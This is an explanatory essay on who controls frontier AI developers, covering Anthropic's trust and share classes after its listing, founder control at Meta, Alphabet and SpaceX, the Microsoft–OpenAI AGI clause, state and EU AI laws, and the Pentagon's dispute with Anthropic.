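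Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. When a seat is empty, the remaining trustees fill it by majority vote, so three of the present four could choose the fifth. They must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The notice gives management a chance to object before the trustees choose, but not the power to veto their choice.

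The trust's influence beyond electing directors is harder to establish. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and its effects on society. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous author loops found from the company's certificate of incorporation that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. In loops's view, the trust could then act through the directors it had chosen. If so, its power over individual decisions would depend on those directors' willingness to use their votes.

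The trust also needs to keep its seats filled. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. That left the board with three directors from the trust and three others: Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by the common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by holders of preferred stock. The trust therefore lacked the board majority it was entitled to during those months. The certificate let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so if the other three had voted together against the trust's directors, Dario Amodei could have cast the deciding vote.

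### What the November 2026 listing changed

Anthropic's final prospectus is dated 18 November 2026, and its shares, offered at $83 each, began trading the next day, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. The founders had no extra votes before the listing. It gave them one share of new Class F stock, which they hold through a company called Founder LLC. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock.

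| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
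| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of seven directors | No |

The general vote fills the three board seats that the trust does not, so the founders now choose all three directors. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock filled one of these seats, so outside investors have lost the only director they chose themselves.

Anthropic could have given its founders ten-vote shares, as Meta and Alphabet do, but the founders would then have lost most of their voting power by giving away their stock as promised. According to Lichtenberg, each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company. If their shares carried ten votes each and all others carried one, they would start with about 53% of the votes. After giving away 80% of their stock, they would own about 2% of the company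 and have about 17% of the votes. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes however little other stock the founders own, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority decides how to use the Class F share, so any four of them control it, as Wise points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). If they cannot reach a majority, the LLC's votes follow the split among the Class A votes. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the LLC for 90 days. With three left, two people could still direct a majority of the general vote.

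After the share disappears, Class A holders will control the general vote. But they won't be able to take over the board quickly, because its directors will then be divided into three groups with three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, and that most large American companies now elect every director each year. Even if shareholders won all three seats filled by the general vote, the trust's directors would still hold a majority.

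The listing also gave employees a vote. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that their Class E shares carry no economic rights, can be voted only on certain matters, and are lost if an employee joins a rival. One such matter appears to be a dispute over the trust's choice of directors. Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust. The mechanism may be the additional approval that, according to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats needs. How much this weakens the trust depends on whether they can overrule it on that one seat or on all four.

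### Two disputes, vote by vote

Suppose that Anthropic has finished a powerful model but not its safety tests. Shareholders want the company to release it at once, before a competitor does, and put a resolution to the general vote. Assume that all the Class A votes support it, including those of the founders' own Class A shares, but that Founder LLC votes against it:

for release: 49.9%

against release: 50.1%

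The resolution fails because of the fixed percentage in the Class F share. In practice, the founders would probably also cast their Class A votes against it and win by more. Even if the resolution passed, the board would still decide whether to release the model.

The shareholders might therefore try to replace the board. The general vote fills three seats, and the founders would win each by the same margin. If four founders changed sides and supported the release, they and the shareholders could elect three directors who agreed with them, but the trust's four directors could still vote to wait and win four to three. To release the model, the founders would have to persuade one of the four or get the trust to replace one.

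A quarrel among the founders would help the shareholders more. Seven people who all vote yes or no cannot tie, but six can split three to three. If a fraction *p* of the Class A votes then favours the release, and the LLC's votes follow in the same proportion, the total in favour is

0.501*p* + 0.499*p* = *p*.

The Class A holders would then decide the resolution and choose the three directors, as if the Class F share did not exist. Those three directors still could not outvote the trust's directors.

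In the second dispute, the trust wants to replace one of its own directors, and the founders want to keep that director. The founders' 50.1% does not help them, because the Class F share does not count in elections for the trust's seats. If the founders and employees can overrule the trust only on the fourth seat, and the director holds one of the other three, the trust wins through its right to elect and remove Class T directors. If they can overrule it on all four, the trust wins only if enough employees side with it.

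The trust cannot install its candidate in the fourth seat without the additional approval. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees win if they combine. If the employees support the trust, the founders cannot win with their share alone. Employees would often have reason to side with the founders, who hired and lead them, although some may have joined because of the mission and be willing to defend it even against the founders.

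A vacancy could matter as much as the choice of director. If the trust removed its fourth director and could not get a replacement approved, the board would have three directors from the trust and three from the founders. Under the rule in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie. If the listed company has kept that rule, the vacancy could let the founders approve an early release that a full board would have rejected by four votes to three.

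The trust has no vote on the other three seats, so it cannot remove Dario Amodei from the board. But the four directors it chooses could dismiss him as chief executive if they all agreed. He would still be a director, and he and his six fellow founders would hold a majority of the votes at the next shareholders' meeting.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the trust ask who will remove the trustees if they do their job badly. The trustees choose one another and may stay as long as their colleagues renew them. Anthropic is not a charity, so no attorney general can hold its directors to its purpose, as one can with the OpenAI Foundation.

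Defenders can reply that trustees who answered to investors would be useless, because the trust exists to resist investors. The one-year terms also let trustees drop a colleague without a fight. This helps if one trustee is bad, but not if a majority has drifted from the trust's purpose.

Jesse Fried, a corporate-law scholar at Harvard, has raised the general problem of guardians whom nobody can remove. In June 2026, Fortune reported the argument that Anthropic had a better governance model than OpenAI because a supermajority of its investors could end the trust. On this view, Anthropic had a remedy if its guardians failed, though it had not resolved the conflict between mission and money. People who worry about safety had long criticised the same power, arguing that if investors can abolish the trust when it costs them too much, it protects the mission only in disputes that matter little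 to them.

The choice between the two sides depends on which failure one fears more. The listing may also have changed who has the power to end the trust. If ending it takes a supermajority in the general vote, nobody can reach one without the founders, who could then protect the trust from investors or join them in abolishing it. If Class A holders decide by themselves, the founders have less say. Either way, KSL reports that even if the Class T stock were lost, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

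The trustees' independence from management is also questionable. Kahn reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he did the company favours as a trustee. But if trustees can expect well-paid jobs at the company, they have a financial reason to please it even though they own no stock. Banning trustees from taking such jobs for a few years after they leave the trust would be a simple remedy with little downside for the trust.

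For years critics also complained that outsiders could not read the trust's rules. On 22 October 2026, Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal still described the trust as opaque, writing that it could appoint the board and block important decisions under provisions that Anthropic had not disclosed (published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). The complaint was fair when he made it. Earlier that month, loops had found no clause in the certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust, and had to guess that the unpublished trust agreement contained one.

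Four days after the article appeared, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its registration statement, according to Rijo. Investors and critics can now check what the trustees may do, so secrecy about the trust agreement is no longer a good objection. loops had also asked for a voting agreement that the trust appeared to be a party to, because it might limit the trust's choice of directors. Rijo lists no document by that name in the filing, but does list a stockholders' agreement that may have replaced it.

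Even with published rules, outsiders know little about how the trustees use their powers. Anthropic has begun to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, and the first, Anthropic (2026), ends with a commentary by the trust. This is a start, but if the trust disagreed with management, it would need somewhere other than the company's own report to say so. The trustees could publish their reasons for choosing or removing each director without revealing any commercial secrets.

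The founders' goals may also change, and their votes will protect the new goals too. They have large fortunes at stake. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $21 billion, and a founder who kept the pledge to give away 80% would still have more than $4 billion in Anthropic stock. Someone in this position can sincerely want safety and still find reasons to think the profitable choice is the safe one. Founders might also keep some of the votes attached to the shares they give away, since Rijo reports that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares of two charities.

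Anthropic's trust limits its founders' control. Even if founders hold a majority of the general vote, they elect only three directors, and the four directors chosen by the trust can outvote those three. According to KSL, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both came to the board through the trust, according to loops. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg can replace any director who opposes him. The case for founder control is much weaker without a body like the trust, because the company's caution then depends entirely on its founder.

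The plans Anthropic described to investors are a harder problem for those who defend founder control. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it will not slow the development of the most advanced models unless the rest of the industry does too. Its plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If the founders think a pause by one company is pointless, they will not pause, even if investors cannot stop them. Freedom from investors may still help them take smaller measures, such as a month of extra tests, and it would let them join an industry-wide agreement without asking shareholders first.

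Public investors have the most obvious grievance, because they can lose money if the founders or trustees judge badly, yet can neither remove nor outvote them. Kahn reports that critics complain the founders' extra votes and the trust would together leave shareholders little say over strategy. Wise found it worrying that as few as four people could control the general vote. But Anthropic did warn buyers, who could have invested elsewhere. Unhappy shareholders can sell their stock or, if they own enough of it, sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the mission.

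That answer is reasonable for a professional investor who read the prospectus, but less convincing for people whose pension funds buy shares in every large listed company. Even so, investors in Meta and Alphabet have accepted much the same arrangement for years, without any promise that the founders would use their votes to serve the public. If keeping control from investors makes a dangerous release less likely, that benefit outweighs their lack of a say.

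Suppliers such as Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the sales, may have more influence than ordinary shareholders even without votes. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it misses a rent payment. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to press for a release. The rights would matter most during a long delay, when Anthropic would have less revenue and need its suppliers' patience. Neither the founders nor the trust can change the terms of those contracts by voting.

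## The case for ordinary shareholder companies under outside rules

No vote inside one company can slow down its rivals. Some people conclude that a developer's legal form matters little, and that safety has to come from laws that bind every developer. They would leave control to shareholders in the usual way and let governments decide which risks a company may take.

Legal scholars made this case about companies in general before the dispute over AI. In *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that managers should answer directly only to shareholders, while contracts and regulation protect everyone else. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita added a further reason in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They argued that directors who are free to look after the public have little incentive to do so, and that the promise of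 such care may weaken support for laws that would require it.

Some AI companies also want outside rules, though not always because they think legal form is unimportant. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, wrote in the Financial Times in January 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate. Anthropic endorsed California's main AI safety law, SB 53, in September 2025, and warned that without such rules developers might cut back their safety work to compete. SB 53 and similar rules in New York and the European Union cover developers according to the computing power they use, regardless of whether a charity or a founder controls them.

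### Why legal form might matter little

Developers with very different founding documents have made similar choices when they needed money. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, sold it to Google in 2014. He already knew the race would depend on who could pay for it, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). OpenAI's charity later gave up the profit caps to attract investors, and Anthropic has told its shareholders that it will not slow down alone.

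A rich shareholder company may even be freer to wait than a developer with a special structure. Alphabet made a net profit of $132.2 billion in 2025 and spent $91.4 billion on data centres and other capital projects. It does not need revenue from its newest model to pay its bills. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, said that winning with their models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, but that Google could do well without having the best one. Google had by then missed three release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. Engineers blamed the delays on neglect of coding skills, not on safety. So Alphabet can afford to release a model late, but this doesn't show that it would choose to hold one back.

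Special structures also leave hard decisions to very few people, such as Anthropic's four trustees and seven founders. The public did not elect them and knows little about how they decide. Legislators can be slow and open to lobbying, but they debate rules in public, and voters can replace them.

A statute can also be clearer than a PBC's duty to balance interests. That duty gives no interest a fixed weight, so two honest directors can make opposite decisions about the same model and both obey the law. A statutory duty to report an accident within fifteen days leaves much less to argue about, and a company cannot escape it by changing its certificate of incorporation.

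xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023, shows how easily a company can escape the PBC's duties. It began as a PBC in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported in August 2025. Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission was pending at the time.

### Who controls the ordinary companies

SpaceX bought xAI with stock in February 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that the deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes in May, a month before the company went public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The offering will have reduced that percentage a little. If SpaceX was worth at least $1.25 trillion after raising $75 billion, the new shares were at most 6% of its stock and a smaller percentage of its votes. Musk would then still hold about 80%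 or more of the votes, unless he had sold or converted some of his own shares.

Musk chooses most of SpaceX's directors through his shares, which carry ten votes each. He can also elect the rest for as long as he holds a majority of all votes, according to the company's amended filing, the *S-1/A*. The company's charter lets him run businesses that compete directly with SpaceX, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026). A director's duty of loyalty would normally make this difficult, so SpaceX's other shareholders have less protection than shareholders in an ordinary company.

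Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, has a much smaller voting majority than Musk and negotiated hard to keep it. He has about 60.6% of the votes and 13.4% of the stock, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). His ten-vote shares become one-vote shares if he sells them. He had promised to fund his philanthropy with Meta stock, and *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) put his possible bill under a proposed California wealth tax at $12 billion. Meta had also decided in late 2025 that it needed outside capital for AI.

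In October 2026 Meta announced that it would create a Class C stock without votes and give all shareholders one share of it for each share they already held. If Class C sells for the same price as the voting stock, Zuckerberg could sell all his Class C shares, halve his stake in Meta to 6.7%, and keep all his votes. Meta can also issue Class C to raise money without reducing his share of the votes. It had little need to do this for AI alone, since Gerut found from a company filing that Meta could have raised about $700 billion before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority.

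The directors who negotiated with Zuckerberg resisted, but he could replace them. Gerut reports that they discussed resigning at one point, and *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California* (Barrett, 2026) describes a condition that he stay for eight years. According to Boardroom Alpha, Meta's management defends his control by saying that it allows a long-term focus and that independent directors provide oversight. Shareholders who want one vote per share answer that his control has allowed governance failures and large penalties.

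Larry Page and Sergey Brin can decide any majority shareholder vote at Alphabet if they agree. On 6 April 2026 Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The shares that give them these votes make up only about 6% of all Alphabet stock.

Outside shareholders might demand more caution if the founders' votes did not outweigh theirs. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, allows a rough test of this. It gives the official results of the June vote and estimates what they would have been without the ten-vote shares.

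| Shareholder proposal | Official support | Estimated support without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Add AI oversight to the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The estimates assume that every ten-vote share went against the proposals. If some did not, outside support was even lower. Outside shareholders want equal votes, but on these figures they would still have defeated all four AI proposals. Some may have accepted the board's answer that it already had a Risk and Compliance Committee, created in October 2025, although it met only once that year. The result supports the argument for outside rules more than the argument for shareholder control, because equal votes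 would make Alphabet's directors answer to more people, but those people have shown little interest in overseeing its AI.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, which had bought the lab and was covering its large losses. One of their ideas was a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They reasoned that no single company should control the powerful AI they were researching, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson that The Verge summarised in May 2021. Google rejected the plan, and DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over.

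DeepMind's founders had sold their votes in 2014, so they could only try to persuade Google. Any independence DeepMind kept depended on Alphabet's management. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and, as Euronext reported, Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without the title of chief executive and reports to Pichai.

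Three engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and reduced the lab's independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research freedom. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) reports that two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said nobody had forced him out.

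Even on Google's account, the company could change DeepMind's management without the consent of anyone outside Alphabet. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that it did so as Hassabis was telling staff he felt AGI was "close at hand". People who want a charity or a trust in control see this power as the danger of an ordinary shareholder company. Supporters of outside rules can reply that if AGI is close, the public needs a law that applies to Google's headquarters as well as to DeepMind.

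### How Microsoft gained power at OpenAI without a majority

Microsoft cannot appoint any of OpenAI's directors, but it gained influence through a contract whose terms on AGI the two companies changed several times.

Microsoft's original rights covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI said on its website that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI. According to AI Productivity, Microsoft's commercial licence would become void if the board decided that it had. In principle, directors with a duty to humanity could therefore keep the most powerful system away from OpenAI's largest investor.

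The two companies later added a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is a poor measure of danger, because a system could be dangerous well before it could earn that much, and a harmless one might earn more.

The October 2025 amendment took the final decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI away from its board. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had done so. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, now including models built after AGI. It also kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI.

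The companies said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026, quoted by Willison, that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it had not changed. Two months later they amended the contract again. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030 (20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*), up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

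Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read those words as the end of the AGI clause. That reading is clearly right about the payments, but Microsoft's announcement mentions neither AGI nor the expert panel, so it leaves open whether the panel still has a role in Microsoft's access to research.

AI Productivity argues that the old clause gave OpenAI a reason to define AGI narrowly, because a broad definition could threaten its most important source of revenue. The amendment removed that incentive, but it also removed a power that the charity's board might have used when the stakes were highest. The charity's right to appoint every director did not prevent this. Supporters of outside rules can fairly cite the episode as evidence that special structures give way to commercial partners.

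Other suppliers have similar ties. Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's chips. According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. Anthropic depends on a rival, SpaceX, which it has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $15 billion a year, about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, so both companies would suffer if the contract ended.

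### The duties that apply to every developer

California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules for the most capable models, which they identify mainly by the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train them. The state laws impose their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
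|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; assess catastrophic risks | Publish and follow a safety framework | Test models; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect models from theft |
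| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects some whistleblowers.

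Neither state law forbids a company to release a dangerous model. Developers set their own limits in safety frameworks and have to keep to them. In 2025 New York's legislature passed a stricter version that would have banned any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The European Commission has more power. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

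The fines differ even more. At its 2025 rate of profit, Alphabet earns enough to cover California's $1 million penalty in about four minutes. A European fine of 3% of its 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion. California's penalty might still matter if it brought bad publicity or a court order, but the money alone would not make Alphabet delay a profitable model.

Outside rules bind even companies that dislike them. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta still has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

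Liability could also give companies a financial reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

The incentive fails when the harm is larger than the company. Suppose an accident has a probability *p* and would cost *L*, and the developer has assets of *A*. Its expected payment is

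*p* × the smaller of *L* and *A*.

If a developer with $1 trillion in assets risks causing a $100 trillion loss, it would bear only 1% of the expected cost. To correct this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes.

Suppose the $100 trillion loss has a one in a million chance of happening, and a smaller accident of the same kind has a one in a hundred chance. The expected cost of the larger loss is then $100 million, and extra damages of $10 billion after the smaller accident would make the developer face that full cost. If the chance of the larger loss were one in ten thousand, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, which would ruin most developers. American courts also rarely allow punitive damages above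 nine times the actual loss. Weil's proposal could work for remote risks if legislators changed the law, but for larger risks a government would have to stop the company beforehand.

### What outside rules might miss

The technology may change faster than legislatures can update their rules. Better algorithms let a company train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may fall below a threshold that once seemed low enough to cover it. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but the legislature has to adopt them, which may take longer than a developer takes to train its next model.

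Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. Under SB 53 a developer chooses its own tests and sends the state a summary of the results. The EU's AI Office can test models itself and demand access to source code, which makes it less dependent on companies, provided it can hire enough people who know what to look for. A company's own directors can question management about a model long before its release, which is a good reason to want independent directors as well as regulators.

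Companies can try to shape the rules that bind them. Meta, which had warned that some state bills could slow AI development, set up a political fund to support California candidates who share its views on AI, according to *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A charity's purpose or a trust's right to choose directors would remain even if a safety law were repealed.

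Control by one person is a more serious problem. Safety laws bind Musk and Zuckerberg like any other owner, but leave them to decide everything the laws don't cover, including what their systems are for. A legislature could require companies to end shares that carry ten votes each after some years, and Alphabet's outside shareholders would evidently welcome it. This would make it harder for one person to misuse a powerful system but, judging by the votes on AI at Alphabet, would do less to make the company cautious.

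The best evidence that legal form still matters comes from the developers' dealings with the Pentagon. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. OpenAI, xAI and others made similar deals, Nolan reports, and only Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google's AI principles once included a public promise about weapons and surveillance, but the company removed it in February 2025, and no trustee or attorney general had the power to object.

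Yet OpenAI signed while a charity controlled it, and Anthropic had already refused to sign when the November listing gave its founders extra votes. The beliefs of Anthropic's leaders may explain the refusal better than the company's legal form does. A law against the uses Anthropic objected to would have bound every company that signed, but the government that would have had to pass it was the one that wanted the restrictions dropped.

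## The case for control by the state, by an international body, or by no one

Control by charities, trustees, founders or shareholders would leave a private organisation in charge of systems that might decide the outcome of wars. Some people think no private organisation should have that power. They propose that a government own or direct the work, that several governments run it together, or that everyone stop until someone can show that superintelligence is safe.

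### Why some people want a government in charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a startup could not handle superintelligence, because it could not protect its models from foreign spies and because a technology of such military importance needs a proper chain of command. He expected companies to keep doing much of the work under government direction, as arms makers do. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

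Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal distrust the companies, and argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that a government should build and run some AI systems itself instead of depending on a few private suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic would stay in private hands, but the government could use its own systems if they refused its terms.

Supporters of state control also appeal to democracy. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He wants the people most accountable to voters to set the terms of war. Voters can remove a president, but nobody outside Anthropic can remove its trustees. However, elections are a weak check on a programme kept secret from voters.

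The United States has nationalised a dangerous technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of the plants that produced material for nuclear weapons. That was easy because the government had paid for the plants. AI developers belong to shareholders, whom the Constitution would require the government to compensate. At its share price in late November 2026, Anthropic alone was worth about $1.5 trillion. A president also could not seize the companies without authority from Congress. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman had needed that authority to take over the steel mills during the Korean War.

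### The tools short of nationalisation

A government can direct a company without buying all of it. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis predicts that the United States will prefer a mix of more limited powers over companies, which cost less and can be tightened one at a time.

One way for a state to control an AI developer is to own part of it. In 2025 the US government bought almost 10% of the chip maker Intel, without a seat on its board. It also took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a single share that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of a model. China has already used a small stake in this way. A state-backed investor owns 1% of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, and appoints one of the subsidiary's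 three directors. State funds from the Gulf own stock in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but control none of them.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president emergency powers over industry, including the power to make companies fill government orders first and to demand information from them. In October 2023, President Biden used the act to order developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No president has used the act to make a developer supply a model.

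The government is also a customer, so it can write its demands into contracts. And it can designate a supplier as a security risk, which excludes that supplier from some or all government work. The Pentagon used both tools on Anthropic in early 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the Pentagon had never before designated an American company as a supply-chain risk.

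### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon banned their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets by themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute over these terms.

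In autumn 2025 the Pentagon planned to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI allowed new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

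The Pentagon held that the law sets limits on the armed forces and that a supplier should not add its own. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, which would be inconsistent with treating Claude as too dangerous to use.

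Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are both military contractors, so Hegseth's ban, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from its main suppliers of computing power.

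The formal designation is dated 3 March. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, that it had asked for a role in approving operations, and that its leaders had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. According to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), that operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

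Michael traced the "approval role" to a December 2025 meeting where he understood Anthropic's leaders to say that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to the two bans. A commander could reasonably object to calling a supplier in the middle of an operation. But that objection concerns one contract term, and the Pentagon could have resolved it by buying from another supplier.

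### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore sued both there and in California on 9 March. The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures within weeks, CBS News reported. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate designation before it, because it did not want to manage the military's choice of AI supplier during a war. The two courts' final rulings also conflicted.

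| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses a covered risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a system, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's power over Claude | It cannot reach a model the Pentagon has installed | It shapes each new version through training |
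| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A chance afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

The different definitions explain part of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts do disagree about motive, since both were judging what the same officials did in the same few days.

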